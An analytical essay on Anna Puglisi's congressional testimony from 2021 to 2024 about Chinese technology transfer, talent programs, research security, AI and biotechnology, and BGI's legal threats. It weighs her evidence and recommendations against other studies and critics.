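# Anna Puglisi's testimony to Congress on China, technology transfer and research security

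## The 2021 Senate Intelligence Committee testimony: how China acquires technology

Anna Puglisi is an American specialist in Chinese science policy and counterintelligence. She trained as a biologist, studied China's science planning as a visiting scholar at Nankai University, and later served as National Counterintelligence Officer for East Asia. She co-wrote *Chinese Industrial Espionage* (2013). The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes it as the first book-length treatment of its topic. After leaving government, she joined the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University.

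Puglisi made her case to Congress in five appearances: before the Senate Intelligence Committee on 4 August 2021, the Commission in February 2023, the Senate Energy Committee on 7 September 2023 and again in February 2025, and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party in September 2024. All five concerned technology transfer, meaning the movement of technology, or the skill to use it, from one country or organisation to another by legal or illegal means.

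In August 2021 the United States already had several defences. Export controls restricted sales of sensitive goods and know-how. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), convened by the Treasury, reviewed foreign purchases of American companies. The Foreign Agents Registration Act required people who lobby for foreign governments to register. For universities, a 1985 directive, NSDD-189, kept fundamental research unrestricted unless it was classified. NSPM-33, a presidential memorandum of January 2021, required disclosure and security rules for federally funded work. Such disclosure and security rules, which protect research from theft, undisclosed foreign ties and misuse by other governments, are known as research security.

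### From a state plan to a working scientist

The Intelligence Committee rarely meets in public, but its chairman, Mark Warner, wanted to bring into the open what it had been telling companies and universities in classified briefings. Puglisi testified alongside Bill Evanina, former director of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser.

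Puglisi's written statement, *Testimony before the SSCI* (2021), starts from China's published plans for science and industry, which name the fields the state wants to lead and assign foreign expertise a part in filling the gaps. In an answer to Senator Martin Heinrich, she described how China seeks to fill them. An organisation in China reports that it lacks some technology or knowledge, the report goes into a central database, and officials distribute it across the world (transcript in Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *Beijing's Long Arm*, 2023).

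Heinrich was asking about *China's Foreign Technology Wish List* (Fedasiuk, Weinstein and Puglisi, 2021), a study Puglisi had co-written three months earlier. It described more than 140 "science and technology diplomats" whom China's science ministry posts to embassies and consulates. The ministry has Chinese firms and institutes fill in "partner search forms" that state what they need. The diplomats look for someone abroad who has it, advise Chinese firms on what to buy or license, and help set up events where Chinese investors meet foreign businesses.

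Puglisi told Heinrich that artificial intelligence and biotechnology showed up most in this research, and that the Chinese consulate in Houston had been one of the American hubs. The study supports both statements. Of 642 diplomatic reports from 2015 to 2020, 171 (27 percent) mentioned keywords related to AI or machine learning, and 190 concerned biopharmaceuticals and medical devices. (The study gives the latter share as 25 percent, but 190 of 642 is nearly 30 percent.) Before it closed in July 2020, the Houston consulate referred more projects than any other Chinese post in the world, and 89 percent of those originating in the United States.

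But the 642 reports describe opportunities that diplomats spotted abroad and advertised to firms at home, not requests from China. They include an automatic floor cleaner and a biodegradable coffee cup. The study reproduces examples of request forms, but its statistics come from the diplomats' reports, so "most requested" is an inference from what the diplomats thought would sell. The United States supplied fewer than 12 percent of the projects, and Russia supplied the most.

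To see whether the diplomats got what they were after, Fedasiuk and colleagues looked at a random sample of 30 targeted companies. Fourteen had partnered with a Chinese firm or otherwise exposed their intellectual property, eight had not, and there was too little information about the other eight. The 14 cases vary in how well they fit the idea that the diplomats' recommendations lead to deals. Drylet, an American wastewater company, fits it well, having signed an agreement with a Nanjing utility group about a year after the diplomats in Houston recommended it. But a South Korean electronics firm was counted because it attended a conference in Chengdu, and a Norwegian company because a Chinese company had bought it, five days before the diplomats filed their report. The researchers' caution that the wish list signals intent and not capability seems right.

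The last step in Puglisi's account relies on what counterintelligence officers call non-traditional collectors: scientists, students and businesspeople, rather than intelligence officers, who acquire technology for a state. They already work on the project, so they know what is worth acquiring. Puglisi told Heinrich about a policy called "serve in place", which she said had appeared in Chinese policy documents since the early 1990s. Under it, officials ask people who live outside China and do not intend to return to fill strategic gaps from where they are. Increasingly, officials want know-how, such as how to run quality control or move a technology out of the laboratory, which export inspectors cannot find by checking shipments.

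Heinrich had asked for illustrative examples from universities or business, and Puglisi described the method but gave no names. The study can't supply such examples either. It followed up only companies, because there was no systematic way to confirm whether researchers at universities and state laboratories were sharing information. The policy and the diplomats' activities are well documented, but how often scientists abroad agree to help is much less so.

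### Why enforcement alone "will fail"

Puglisi wrote that traditional counterintelligence looks for intelligence officers, military end uses and illegal acts. She warned that "we will fail" if the United States worries only about those. She repeated the point when Senator Richard Burr asked what his summary of the threat had left out.

Puglisi argued that a collaboration or business deal may begin legitimately and later drift into a grey area without anyone breaking a law. She added that Chinese scientists and businesspeople must respond if their government or security services ask for information, whatever they privately think. Since China's policy of military-civil fusion makes civilian research serve the armed forces, an export rule that restricts military buyers but exempts civilian ones relies on a distinction that the Chinese government doesn't observe. When Senator Kirsten Gillibrand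 asked what was new, given that Russia had also tried to steal American technology, Puglisi answered that the Soviet effort had been heavily military, while China's reaches far into civilian industry and runs through central programs that are decades old.

Evanina said that a researcher may do high-level work at an institute for years and then get a phone call from someone back home. Such a person doesn't know they are the agent of a foreign power, so they won't register under a law that requires foreign agents to do so.

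This is persuasive about the gap but less so about the remedy. If the conduct is legal, prosecutors can't act against it, and somebody has to decide which lawful relationships a free country should discourage. Puglisi told Senator John Cornyn that policymakers should start from the outcome they want and design programs for dealing with "a non-rules-based entity". Her answer suggests a general approach but doesn't yet give policymakers a rule for deciding which relationships to discourage.

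### The three cases

For evidence of harm the written statement offered cases from wind power, agriculture and medicine.

American Superconductor (AMSC) made the software that regulates the flow of electricity between wind turbines and the grid, and the Chinese manufacturer Sinovel was its main customer. By Puglisi's account, an AMSC employee received $15,000 in March 2011 to give that software to Sinovel, which then stopped buying from AMSC. AMSC's share price fell 40 percent in a day, and 500 of its 700 employees lost their jobs over two years.

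The core of Puglisi's account is well supported. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Court Imposes Maximum Fine on Sinovel Wind Group for Theft*, an engineer at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary secretly downloaded the source code on 7 March 2011, and a Wisconsin jury later convicted Sinovel of stealing trade secrets. Some details are less certain. An Austrian prosecutor told Recharge, a wind industry publication, that the engineer admitted to taking about €15,000, or $20,500, so Puglisi may have given a euro figure in dollars. Fox Business, in *American Superconductor Cuts Outlook, Shares Plunge*, put the one-day fall in AMSC's shares at nearly 50 percent. The Justice Department reported that almost 700 jobs were lost, over half the workforce, which contradicts Puglisi's figure of 700 jobs in total before the cuts.

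These corrections don't make the theft look smaller, but AMSC's dependence on Sinovel complicates the story. *It Was a Company With a Lot of Promise* (WGBH, 2018) reports that Sinovel had provided three-quarters of AMSC's revenue. A supplier that loses such a customer is in deep trouble with or without a theft. Sinovel also told the trade press that it had stopped paying because the products were faulty, as Power Magazine noted. The court nonetheless put the losses from the theft at more than $550 million. It fined Sinovel $1.5 million, the legal maximum, and the settlement gave AMSC $57.5 million, about a tenth of the loss, seven years after the event. The case is decent evidence that prosecution comes too late to save the victim, but it is of little use for judging non-traditional collectors who act in a legal grey area, because bribing an engineer to steal source code is plainly a crime.

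Mo Hailong's case follows the same pattern. A field manager for the seed company Pioneer found Mo digging in a test plot in 2011, according to FERN, a food and farming news service. Mo pleaded guilty to a long-running conspiracy to steal corn seed from Pioneer and Monsanto. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Conspiracy to Steal Trade Secrets* records a sentence of 36 months and the forfeiture of two farms. The stolen seeds were inbred parent lines, which breeders use to produce the hybrids that farmers buy, so a handful could carry years of research. Puglisi said Mo ran the seed subsidiary, Kings Nower, but the Justice Department said he was director of international business at its parent company, DBN. She concluded that "China still acquired the technology", but the department's account establishes only the theft and its purpose, not what DBN managed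 to grow. The case does show that a cornfield can be an intelligence target, and that a company's security staff and the FBI caught the culprit by ordinary means.

The case at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston most closely matches Puglisi's warning but has the least public documentation. Scientists there reviewed grant applications for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, under a duty of confidentiality. Puglisi wrote that reviewers sent applications to colleagues in China, who used them to set up "shadow labs". She cited The Cancer Letter's *MD Anderson researchers ousted as NIH and FBI target diversion* (2019), which reported that the center had sanctioned three faculty members for failing to keep grant reviews confidential and to disclose outside funding and foreign posts. Pulse Uganda's *Wary of Chinese Espionage, Houston Cancer Center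 Chose to Fire 3 Scientists* described redacted investigative reports of at least one confidential application being sent to a scientist in China.

The leak happened, but it is less clear whether ideas were stolen. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Texas cancer center ousts 3 Chinese scientists over data theft concerns* (2019), the original newspaper investigation did not specify what evidence of intellectual-property theft had been found. Of the five researchers NIH had named, the center decided that one did not deserve dismissal and later cleared another, according to The Scientist's *Three Researchers Ousted from MD Anderson*. Such leaks were also not typical of what NIH was finding nationally. Michael Lauer, who led the NIH inquiries, reported that 70 percent of the researchers in its cases, 133 people, had failed to disclose a foreign grant and 54 percent a talent program, a government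 scheme that recruits experts abroad. According to Science, only about 5 percent of cases involved peer review, which would be nine or ten cases.

Three cases chosen for their force can't show how common these practices are, and Puglisi did not estimate a total. Warner, Vice Chairman Marco Rubio and Evanina gave the hearing's famous estimate, that China steals between $300 billion and $600 billion of American intellectual property a year. Warner attributed it to the FBI. The top of that range is double the bottom, so it is a rough guess at best, and the three cases don't help narrow it.

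### What Puglisi recommended

She ended with five recommendations, and a legislator could act on some of them far more readily than on others.

Puglisi's most usable recommendation concerns transparency. She wanted universities, research institutes and state and local governments to report more of the foreign money they receive, and wanted universities and laboratories to set clear rules on joining talent programs. Her reason was what she called a conflict of commitment, in which a researcher who signs up with a second institution takes on obligations that compete with those to the main employer, even if no secret changes hands. She told the senators that the rules on talent programs should be "country agnostic". NSPM-33 had already begun to require disclosure from federally funded researchers, so her larger request was to extend disclosure to institutions and local governments.

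On reciprocity, she proposed making China's access to American institutions and large scientific facilities depend on whether China shares its own data. She did not say which agreements China had broken or who would decide to cut off access. She made a broad call to invest at home, build research security into future funding and stop buying whatever is cheapest. It included one small, practical idea, paying for laboratory experience for students who work their way through college. For cooperation with allies, she proposed new innovation hubs with Europe and Japan and, in her spoken remarks, a shared assessment of risks. The remaining recommendation, to "face the facts" that China's system runs on different rules, is a premise with no specific action attached. She gave no budget or deadline for any of the five recommendations.

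### The profiling objection

Critics reply that investigators will end up looking for Chinese names, however carefully officials word such policies. The Los Angeles Times reported that when MD Anderson dismissed three ethnically Chinese researchers, Frank Wu of the Committee of 100, a group of prominent Chinese Americans, told the Houston Chronicle that the national interest lay in welcoming people rather than stereotyping them by origin.

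In August 2021, the Justice Department's China Initiative was a current example of the problem raised in the objection. Attorney General Jeff Sessions had launched it in 2018 to pursue economic espionage, and universities were expressly among its concerns. Prosecutors charged about two dozen academic scientists, most of them of Chinese origin, according to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*. Physics World reported in *Survey finds a third of Chinese scientists in the US feel unwelcome* that most of the cases against scientists ended in acquittals or hung juries. The department closed the program in February 2022, citing a perception that it unfairly portrayed people of Chinese origin as disloyal. In the editorial *The China Initiative must end*, Thorp (2022), editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, found very little evidence, if any, that trade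 secrets had reached China prematurely.

Prosecutors won convictions in the AMSC and seed company cases because someone had stolen something. In the cases against academics, they often tried to treat affiliations and paperwork as crimes, and juries were reluctant to convict. This record fits Puglisi's claim that criminal law is the wrong tool for the grey area, but it also shows the risk of a government acting there with the tools it already has.

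The harm to science looks real, though its size is uncertain. The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, in *Reverse Brain Drain?*, found that departures of China-born scientists from the United States rose by 75 percent after the Initiative began in 2018, with two-thirds of those who left going to China. Among the scientists of Chinese descent in its survey figures, 61 percent had considered leaving and 45 percent were avoiding federal grant applications. The Initiative did not necessarily cause the rise in departures, since the pandemic and better jobs in China fall in the same years, but those factors are a weaker explanation for the reluctance to apply for grants. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* found that after the NIH investigations, researchers who had previously collaborated with China published less in the life sciences and their work had less impact.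 Most of the 12 scientists interviewed for it said that the investigations had hurt their research.

More recent evidence is mixed. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that most leading Chinese-origin AI researchers already in the United States had stayed, but that more of their talented peers seemed never to leave China. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) reported more than a dozen very prominent departures for China so far that year. Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, argues that US policymakers are asking the wrong question, because Chinese students have strengthened American science for decades and the country stands to lose that benefit by abandoning openness.

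Puglisi would accept a good deal of this. She opens her statement by rejecting ethnic profiling, and says that both "closing our eyes" and "closing our doors" only benefit China, since closing doors discredits every effort to deal with the problem and deprives the country of its foreign-born scientists. She also pointed out that Beijing increasingly recruits people who are not ethnically Chinese. (The engineer who sold AMSC's code was a Serb.) Her argument is weaker when she says that Beijing promotes any change in US policy as ethnic profiling to divert attention. That may well be true, but it has no bearing on whether a particular investigation was fair, and it makes an honest complaint easier to dismiss. She also wrote that people who come from China are "to a greater or lesser extent beholden to China's system". That premise attaches suspicion to nationality, which her proposal for country-agnostic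 disclosure rules is supposed to avoid. Neutral rules also don't guarantee neutral results. Lauer reported that in the vast majority of the NIH cases, the researcher under investigation was an Asian man in his fifties.

Senator Roy Blunt said that nothing makes more friends for the United States than time spent there, and he asked about the dangers of closing the door to young Chinese people. Puglisi replied that policy should distinguish undergraduates from graduate students, and graduate students in general from those in sensitive fields. She also raised the pressure Beijing can put on students whose families are still in China. Blunt answered that those students can't understand the United States in the same way without being there, and that an undergraduate outside research is different from someone sending results to a "mock lab" in China. He then moved on to Pottinger before anyone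 had said which graduate fields should count as sensitive or who would decide.

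## The 2023 testimony: talent, artificial intelligence and biotechnology

Between Puglisi's first and second appearances, Congress turned part of the argument into law. The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, known mainly for its subsidies to American chip factories, also sets research security rules for people who apply for federal research money. It gave federal agencies two years to bar participants in a "malign foreign talent recruitment program" from their grants.

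A program must meet two tests to count as malign. First, it must offer a reward, such as pay, research funding or a title, in return for conduct listed in the Act. This includes transferring intellectual property without permission, recruiting other people, hiding the arrangement from an employer, and taking on a conflict of commitment that breaks the terms of a grant. Second, the program must have a sponsor in a country of concern (the Act names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea), or the program or its host institution must appear on a Defense Department list. The Act also requires research security training for applicants, and universities funded by the National Science Foundation must report gifts and contracts of $50,000 or more from those countries.

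Puglisi got the clear rules on talent programs she had asked for, but they were not "country agnostic" as she had wanted. They also do not cover much of the grey area. Their definition requires a reward, so it excludes a scientist abroad who answers a request from home and gets nothing in return.

### Why a belief in a lasting lead matters

On 24 February 2023 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission held a hearing on whether Chinese schools and universities can supply the workforce that Beijing's plans require. Robin Cleveland, its co-chair, wondered whether Washington was overstating the threat from a country without enough educated workers, according to the transcript in the Commission's *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Educating and Training the Next Generation Workforce* (2023). Puglisi, who by then ran CSET's biotechnology programs, thought such doubts rested on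 bad assumptions: that innovation needs democracy, that it needs Western institutions such as venture capital and DARPA (the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research), and that Chinese schooling produces scientists who don't take risks.

Her practical objection was that a company or laboratory that believes it will always be five or ten years ahead sees little danger in sharing a technique or training a visitor. The risk is greater if the visitor comes from a peer competitor. Puglisi wrote that this belief had influenced how willing Americans were to share technology and train students in the early years, but she named no institution that had reasoned this way. Commissioner Michael Wessel gave the closest example. He recalled visiting a Jeep plant in Beijing in the 1980s, where workers pushed cars around on dollies, and a McDonnell Douglas operation where Americans were teaching China how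 to assemble aircraft.

People in such exchanges carry mostly tacit knowledge, the skill that nobody has written down. Puglisi considered it as important as funding, equipment and data, and drew on her own time in laboratories to explain why. Scientists who trained abroad ask different questions and teach their students differently. Undergraduate research projects, which Americans take for granted, were once rare in China and are now normal at its top universities. A policy aimed at technology therefore ends up aimed at people, because a stolen blueprint helps only those who already know how to use it and a returning professor can train a whole department.

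### The talent plans and what they achieved

Thousand Talents, which recruits leading scientists from abroad, is the best known of China's talent programs, but Puglisi said there were hundreds. Her written statement listed several of the plans behind them. The National Medium and Long-term Talent Development Plan (2010–2020) set numerical targets for talent. A 2017 plan for a national technology transfer system called for "high-level overseas talent", both ethnic Chinese and other foreign scientists. The China Association for Science and Technology set up the HOME program in 2004 to enlist experts overseas to help the motherland, and the program had 29 projects in 2019. A 2016 guide for manufacturing called for 1,000 foreign experts, preferably from famous companies.

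That last document also forecast a shortfall of nearly 30 million workers in ten key manufacturing fields by 2025, according to CSIS (2022), a Washington think tank. China could not fill a gap that large by recruiting experts abroad, so it would have to train workers at home.

Commissioner Jacob Helberg asked how much of China's technological progress came from overseas talent, how much from training at home and how much from theft. Puglisi said it was a product of all three but gave no proportions. She later said that many of China's successes came from policies 10 or 20 years old, "especially the talent programs".

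Another witness that day, Dahlia Peterson, also of CSET, gave reason to doubt this. She said that despite two decades of recruitment drives, Chinese nationals abroad mostly did not return, or returned only part-time, largely because they were wary of working in China and of workplace politics there. According to a study in *Science* that she cited, recruits to the youth branch of Thousand Talents were strong scientists who became more productive after moving because they had more money and research resources, but the very best candidates tended to turn the offer down and went on to do even better. Five years after graduating, 91 percent of top Chinese students with American doctorates in AI were still in the United States.

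The programs bring back good people, though not usually the best. The gain in the *Science* study came from Chinese funding, so it isn't evidence that recruits brought American secrets with them. But counting the recruits' own papers misses their effect on their students, which Puglisi cared about most. The rise in departures after 2018 is also inconclusive, since some of those scientists may have left because of American suspicion rather than a Chinese offer. Beijing is still interested in talent. *Where China stands in the global race for talent* (2024), from MERICS and the Hinrich Foundation, found that talent was becoming as central to Beijing's planning as "workers" were under Mao.

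### State Key Laboratories and military-civil fusion

Many returning scientists work in State Key Laboratories, elite research units that receive money and direction from the central government and are usually part of a university or company. Puglisi described them as a bridge over the "valley of death", the stage between discovery and product when many ideas run out of money. *China's State Key Laboratory System* (Weinstein, Lee and colleagues, 2022), which Puglisi co-wrote, reports that China began building the laboratories in 1984 and that the World Bank supplied $86 million towards the first 81. It identifies 469 of them, more in biology than in any other field.

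Puglisi told the Commission that at 59 of these laboratories, 10 percent of the staff, or 304 people, held talent plan awards. Weinstein and colleagues had 285 government-run laboratories in their dataset, but only these 59 published both their staff numbers and their awards. Laboratories with no award-holders have little reason to report that, so the true share may well be lower. The count covers two schemes, Thousand Talents and Changjiang Scholars, and the second also honours academics who already work in China. (The study's average of nine award-holders per laboratory can't be right, since 304 divided by 59 is about five.) The 10 percent figure shows that the laboratories and the talent plans overlap, but not how many people came from the United States or what they brought.

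Military-civil fusion worried Puglisi more than any other part of the system. She wrote that China says it will use any knowledge it acquires for its military, and that this is "not conjecture, profiling, or analysis" but a position stated for decades. Her main evidence was a 2017 five-year plan that calls for military and civilian researchers to share work in fields such as quantum computing, neuroscience and brain-inspired research, with help from foreign outreach. She added in an answer that knowledge moves in both directions, and gave batteries as an example of military work helping civilian industry.

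CSET's *The PRC's Domestic Approach* (2023) calls the close links among military, private and public research a distinctive feature of Chinese technology. But tighter integration was still among the reforms listed in the Hoover Institution's *China Refocuses Its Science and Technology Ecosystem* (2025), a sign that these groups weren't working together enough. Either way, an American university can't tell from a visitor's civilian affiliation where the work will end up.

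### Ding's objection

Puglisi saw both strengths and weaknesses in Chinese higher education. She said the state could set curricula, steer students into chosen fields, and direct universities, institutes and companies toward a single goal. It could also sustain funding for years and use access to the Chinese market to get foreign companies to train people. The weaknesses she listed were rigid teaching, a lack of academic freedom and a steep drop in quality below the top universities. She argued that the top tier can serve the military and produce serious competitors even while the lower tier struggles.

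Central direction can also be a weakness. The Jamestown Foundation's *Talent Policies Drive Tech Race While Party Courts Sinologists* cites a report that one province ordered its universities to drop two-fifths of their courses of study, especially those unrelated to the industries it favours. If the planners have guessed wrong about which industries will matter, their mistake affects the whole province.

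Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who sat on the same panel, argued that Americans should measure how well a country gets new technology into ordinary businesses, because long-run growth depends on that rather than on which country invents the technology first. Ding calls this ability diffusion capacity and argued that China has a "diffusion deficit". To measure it, he divided the dozens of indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index, which ranks countries, into innovation and diffusion groups. China's average rank was 13.8 on innovation and 47.2 on diffusion, compared with 11.9 and 26.9 for the United States.

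AI showed the same pattern. Ding counted 29 Chinese universities with at least one researcher who had a paper at a leading AI conference in 2020–2021, compared with 159 in the United States. Ding saw a precedent in the Soviet Union, which produced more PhD graduates than the United States and often built the first example of a technology quickly, but was slow to spread new technology because it had no market to do so. Ding's first recommendation to Congress was to keep calm, because exaggerating a rival's strength is also dangerous, as when Americans feared a "missile gap" that didn't exist.

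The index is rough, because Ding chose how to group the indicators and averaging their ranks gives them all equal weight. Commissioner Alex Wong noticed that it relied heavily on information technology and asked whether the deficit extended to aerospace or biotechnology. Ding answered that computing changes every other industry, while an advance in aerospace doesn't. That is a good reason to care about computing, but it doesn't show whether biotechnology has the same deficit.

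Puglisi replied that China was already working on diffusion, through the State Key Laboratories and through "industrial clusters" that bring together universities, institutes and companies. She told Congress to watch the rate of change rather than the present position. She also doubted that indicators built for market economies suit a country where success can mean something else. That is fair up to a point, but she didn't offer the other measures of failure her argument needs if it sets aside the usual ones.

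Her argument that an inefficient system can still do harm was stronger. China's approach may prove unsustainable, she wrote, but the Soviet Union took 75 years to fail, and a state that accepts waste can meanwhile spend enough to lead an industry. Her examples were 5G and DNA sequencing. Foreign competitors that have to earn a profit may go out of business long before the subsidies run out.

Ding granted that China could cause a lot of problems even if it never fully caught up, and said that he and Puglisi were partly answering different questions, one about military capabilities and the other about productivity. Commissioner Aaron Friedberg suggested that they were describing different periods, Ding the coming decades and Puglisi the near to medium term. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Educating and Training Its Next Generation Workforce* (2023) later drew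 much the same distinction, predicting that state-led programs in AI and semiconductors would challenge the United States in the near term but that weak schooling would hold China back in the long term. The remaining disagreement is about policy. Leaving things as they are is defensible if time is on the American side, as Ding believes, but Puglisi feared that whole industries would be lost in the meantime.

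### The September hearing on AI

On 7 September 2023 the Senate Energy Committee met to discuss AI and the Department of Energy (DOE), which oversees 17 national laboratories. Taylor (2023) reported in *Manchin Seeks to Expand DOE Role in AI Research* that the committee's chairman, Joe Manchin, argued that the department's supercomputers and experience with huge datasets gave it "natural leadership" in AI. Deputy Energy Secretary David Turk described data from the department's 34 user facilities as the fuel for AI breakthroughs, according to Rev's transcript, *Senate Committee Hearing on AI and U.S. Competitiveness*. The department also had the world's fastest computer, Frontier, which could do a billion billion calculations a second.

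Manchin and the other witnesses made the case for the computers. Puglisi had broader reasons for thinking the laboratories were a target. In her written statement, *Testimony before the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources* (2023), she pointed out that they cover every stage of a technology, from basic research to application, and train the people who will work on it. She added that their research gives outsiders "a window into the priorities of the U.S. government".

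Little of the statement is about AI in particular. It quotes Xi Jinping saying in 2018 that China must control AI and keep it securely in its own hands, and it cites China's 2017 AI development plan, which gives foreign talent a role. It also says that more than half of the 642 projects advertised by China's science diplomats concerned AI or biotechnology. The counts in the study behind this figure support it only if fewer than 40 projects are counted under both AI and biotechnology.

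The rest of the testimony would apply to almost any technology. Puglisi listed about 2,000 technology parks and transfer centres in China and a workforce of 100,000 that collects published scientific information from abroad. She wrote that this operation's budget can exceed state spending on research, a claim that rests on a 2006 article and is hard to believe. She also named four laws which, in her reading, oblige Chinese visitors to hand over data on request, regardless of any restrictions an American laboratory has placed on it. The National Security Law and the National Intelligence Law do impose a general duty on citizens to assist. But the article she cites from the Cyber Security Law binds network operators, and the one from the Counterterrorism Law concerns counterterrorism work. The four laws are also not evidence of how often such requests are made.

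Most of the hearing's claims about China's position in AI came from the senators. Manchin compared a forecast of $26 billion in annual Chinese AI investment with $3.3 billion in US government spending, but the first figure covers the whole country and the second only the government's budget. He also called Baidu's new chatbot, Ernie Bot, comparable to ChatGPT. As of late 2026, the strongest public models are American. The best Chinese models are some months behind, though they lead among models that anyone can download. That supports Ding's expectation that the American lead would last, but the lead is much shorter than the five or ten years that Puglisi warned against taking for granted.

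Senator John Barrasso said in his opening remarks that China had "targeted" more than 160 Chinese researchers at a nuclear weapons laboratory. He later said that 162 of them had stolen sensitive material. The number probably comes from a report by the commercial intelligence firm Strider (2022). Its summary describes China's recruitment of people who had worked at Los Alamos and says that nobody knows how far such recruitment extends in government laboratories. Hiring former employees isn't theft, and Puglisi didn't describe it as theft.

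### Where AI meets biotechnology

Manchin was alarmed by an MIT exercise in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots for an hour and got four suggestions for possible pandemic pathogens, along with explanations of how to make them from synthetic DNA. Puglisi was less alarmed. She said that many steps, including a lot of biology, lie between having a genetic sequence and causing large-scale damage. She makes the same point about know-how when she discusses Chinese collectors.

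Her concern was about data and who controls it. In February she had described a race "from genotype to phenotype", an effort to work out what genes do that could improve medicine or serve an authoritarian government. AI helps by finding patterns across very large numbers of genomes. Her examples included a centre at Shanghai Jiaotong University that uses AI to predict disease and a laboratory at Nankai University that works on surgical robots and brain-computer interfaces. The state has continued to fund work that combines AI with biotechnology. The Jamestown Foundation's *Brain-Computer Interface Systems, Qiyuan Lab, and the PRC's AI Push* describes a network of large government-funded laboratories, one of which, in Beijing, was hiring specialists in brain-computer interfaces.

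However, access to the data is mostly one-way. Puglisi told the Commission that some recent genomics papers in Western journals had left out their sequences, with a note that the Chinese government doesn't allow the sequences to be exported. She didn't name the papers, but her complaint was far more specific than any she had made about reciprocity in 2021.

### What Puglisi recommended in 2023

In her September statement, Puglisi kept the five headings she used in 2021 and their main proposals: research security built into funding, value to the nation put before lowest cost, paid laboratory experience for students, wider reporting of foreign money, clear rules on talent programs, reciprocal access to data and facilities, and innovation hubs with allies. She also called for support networks for groups with few members in science. In February she had also urged the country to maintain its large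 scientific facilities and identify the fields where market forces and national security conflict. The Quincy Institute has since argued that replacing what foreign researchers contribute would take major new investment, and that there is little evidence of such investment.

On transparency, she wanted the government to expose the Communist Party's influence campaigns. She called recent action by DOE and some universities on talent programs a good first step that didn't address the whole problem, and asked for a long-term strategy towards a state with a very different system. None of these recommendations is specific to AI, and none covers chips, AI models or who may use the department's supercomputers.

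Her spoken answers were more practical. She told Senator Catherine Cortez Masto that the country also needs skilled workers without advanced degrees, and that their training should begin in school. In answer to Barrasso, she recommended following up on researchers' affiliations and investing in homegrown talent. She also praised DOE's risk matrix, a ranking of technologies by sensitivity, because not all research carries the same risk. Senator Blunt's 2021 exchange had left open which fields count as sensitive and who decides, and the matrix partly answers this. Turk explained that it covers six technology areas, including AI, and that DOE revises it every year with advice from a standing group of laboratory and headquarters staff. Puglisi's proposals included no equivalent for universities.

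## The 2024 House testimony: BGI and legal threats against researchers

In her first three appearances before Congress, Puglisi mostly described China's system of technology transfer. In May 2024 she published a long report about BGI, and by July she had received letters from two sets of lawyers.

BGI, a group based in Shenzhen, sequences genomes, reading the order of the chemical letters in DNA. It grew out of an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Puglisi's report, *China, Biotechnology and BGI* (2024), treats BGI Genomics and MGI Tech, both listed on Chinese stock exchanges, as part of the group. MGI sells sequencing machines and has an American subsidiary, Complete Genomics.

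### What the report claimed

The report argues that a company can be nominally private and still have state backing. CSET found that 59 percent of BGI's shares trade publicly, and that state-linked and BGI-affiliated holders together own 57 percent of the company through those shares. The report gives these figures for BGI Group, but the group isn't listed, so they presumably describe BGI Genomics. The comparable figure for MGI is 69 percent.

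The problem with these totals is that they combine state ownership with insiders' private stakes. According to the report itself, BGI's co-founder Wang Jian owns 52 percent of MGI through two holding companies, which leaves at most 48 percent for the state and everyone else. But Wang chairs both BGI Group and MGI, which makes it hard to accept the claim by BGI Group (2024) that MGI is an independent company with its own board.

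The evidence on funding is stronger. Both companies have taken investment from government guidance funds, which are public-private funds meant to earn a return and advance the state's industrial policy. They have raised more from state-owned enterprises, and the report concludes that the state is their main source of funding. BGI compares such investment to American public pension funds buying shares, but guidance funds, unlike pension funds, exist partly to build up the industries Beijing has chosen. In 2021 BGI said the group had no government capital, according to Global Times' *Gene firm refutes accusations of ties to Chinese military* (2021). BGI's two positions are compatible only if the state's money went into the subsidiaries and not the parent.

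The report also found that some executives hold posts in State Key Laboratories or guidance funds, though its leading example, Wang, mainly shows how closely BGI and MGI overlap.

It cites Order 551 as an example of market protection. This 2021 "Buy China" procurement policy covers 315 products, 178 of them medical. MGI's sequencers are on the list, and MGI has openly called the shift to domestic suppliers a chance to gain market share. Foreign suppliers such as Illumina and Thermo Fisher stand to lose market share. Puglisi added in her *Testimony before the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party* (2024) that MGI had grown significantly in five years, from almost no share of the Chinese market.

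Puglisi argues that this matters because the country that supplies the sequencers can set technical standards and make others depend on it, as she believes China did with Huawei and 5G. State support lets BGI charge less, so laboratories abroad choose it as a partner. Chinese researchers also benefit from the one-way access to genomic data that she described in 2023.

BGI denies that it collects Americans' data. In January 2024 it said that it served only institutional clients in the United States, that these clients removed identifying information before sending samples, and that it sequenced the samples in North America and Europe. It also said that its research arm runs China's national gene bank under a government contract, much as contractors run American national laboratories, and that BGI's test data isn't stored there. By December 2025 it said that it had no access to Americans' genetic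 data at all (BGI Group, 2025). This stronger claim is hard to reconcile with the earlier one unless BGI had stopped sequencing American samples in the meantime.

### The letters and Georgetown's answer

CSET published the report on 9 May 2024, after Puglisi had left. In a letter on 17 June, BGI's lawyers called the report defamatory and asked Puglisi and CSET to retract it, say it was wrong and stop discussing the analysis. Lawyers for MGI sent a letter in July asking for changes. Both letters came from established law firms in Washington.

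Puglisi said the companies objected to what the report said about their ties to the state and the advantages Chinese policy gives them. In her written statement, she said they also objected to its claim that biotechnology is a national security issue. In her spoken remarks, she instead listed the report's discussion of China's use of genomic data, including data from ethnic minorities in Xinjiang, as the third objection.

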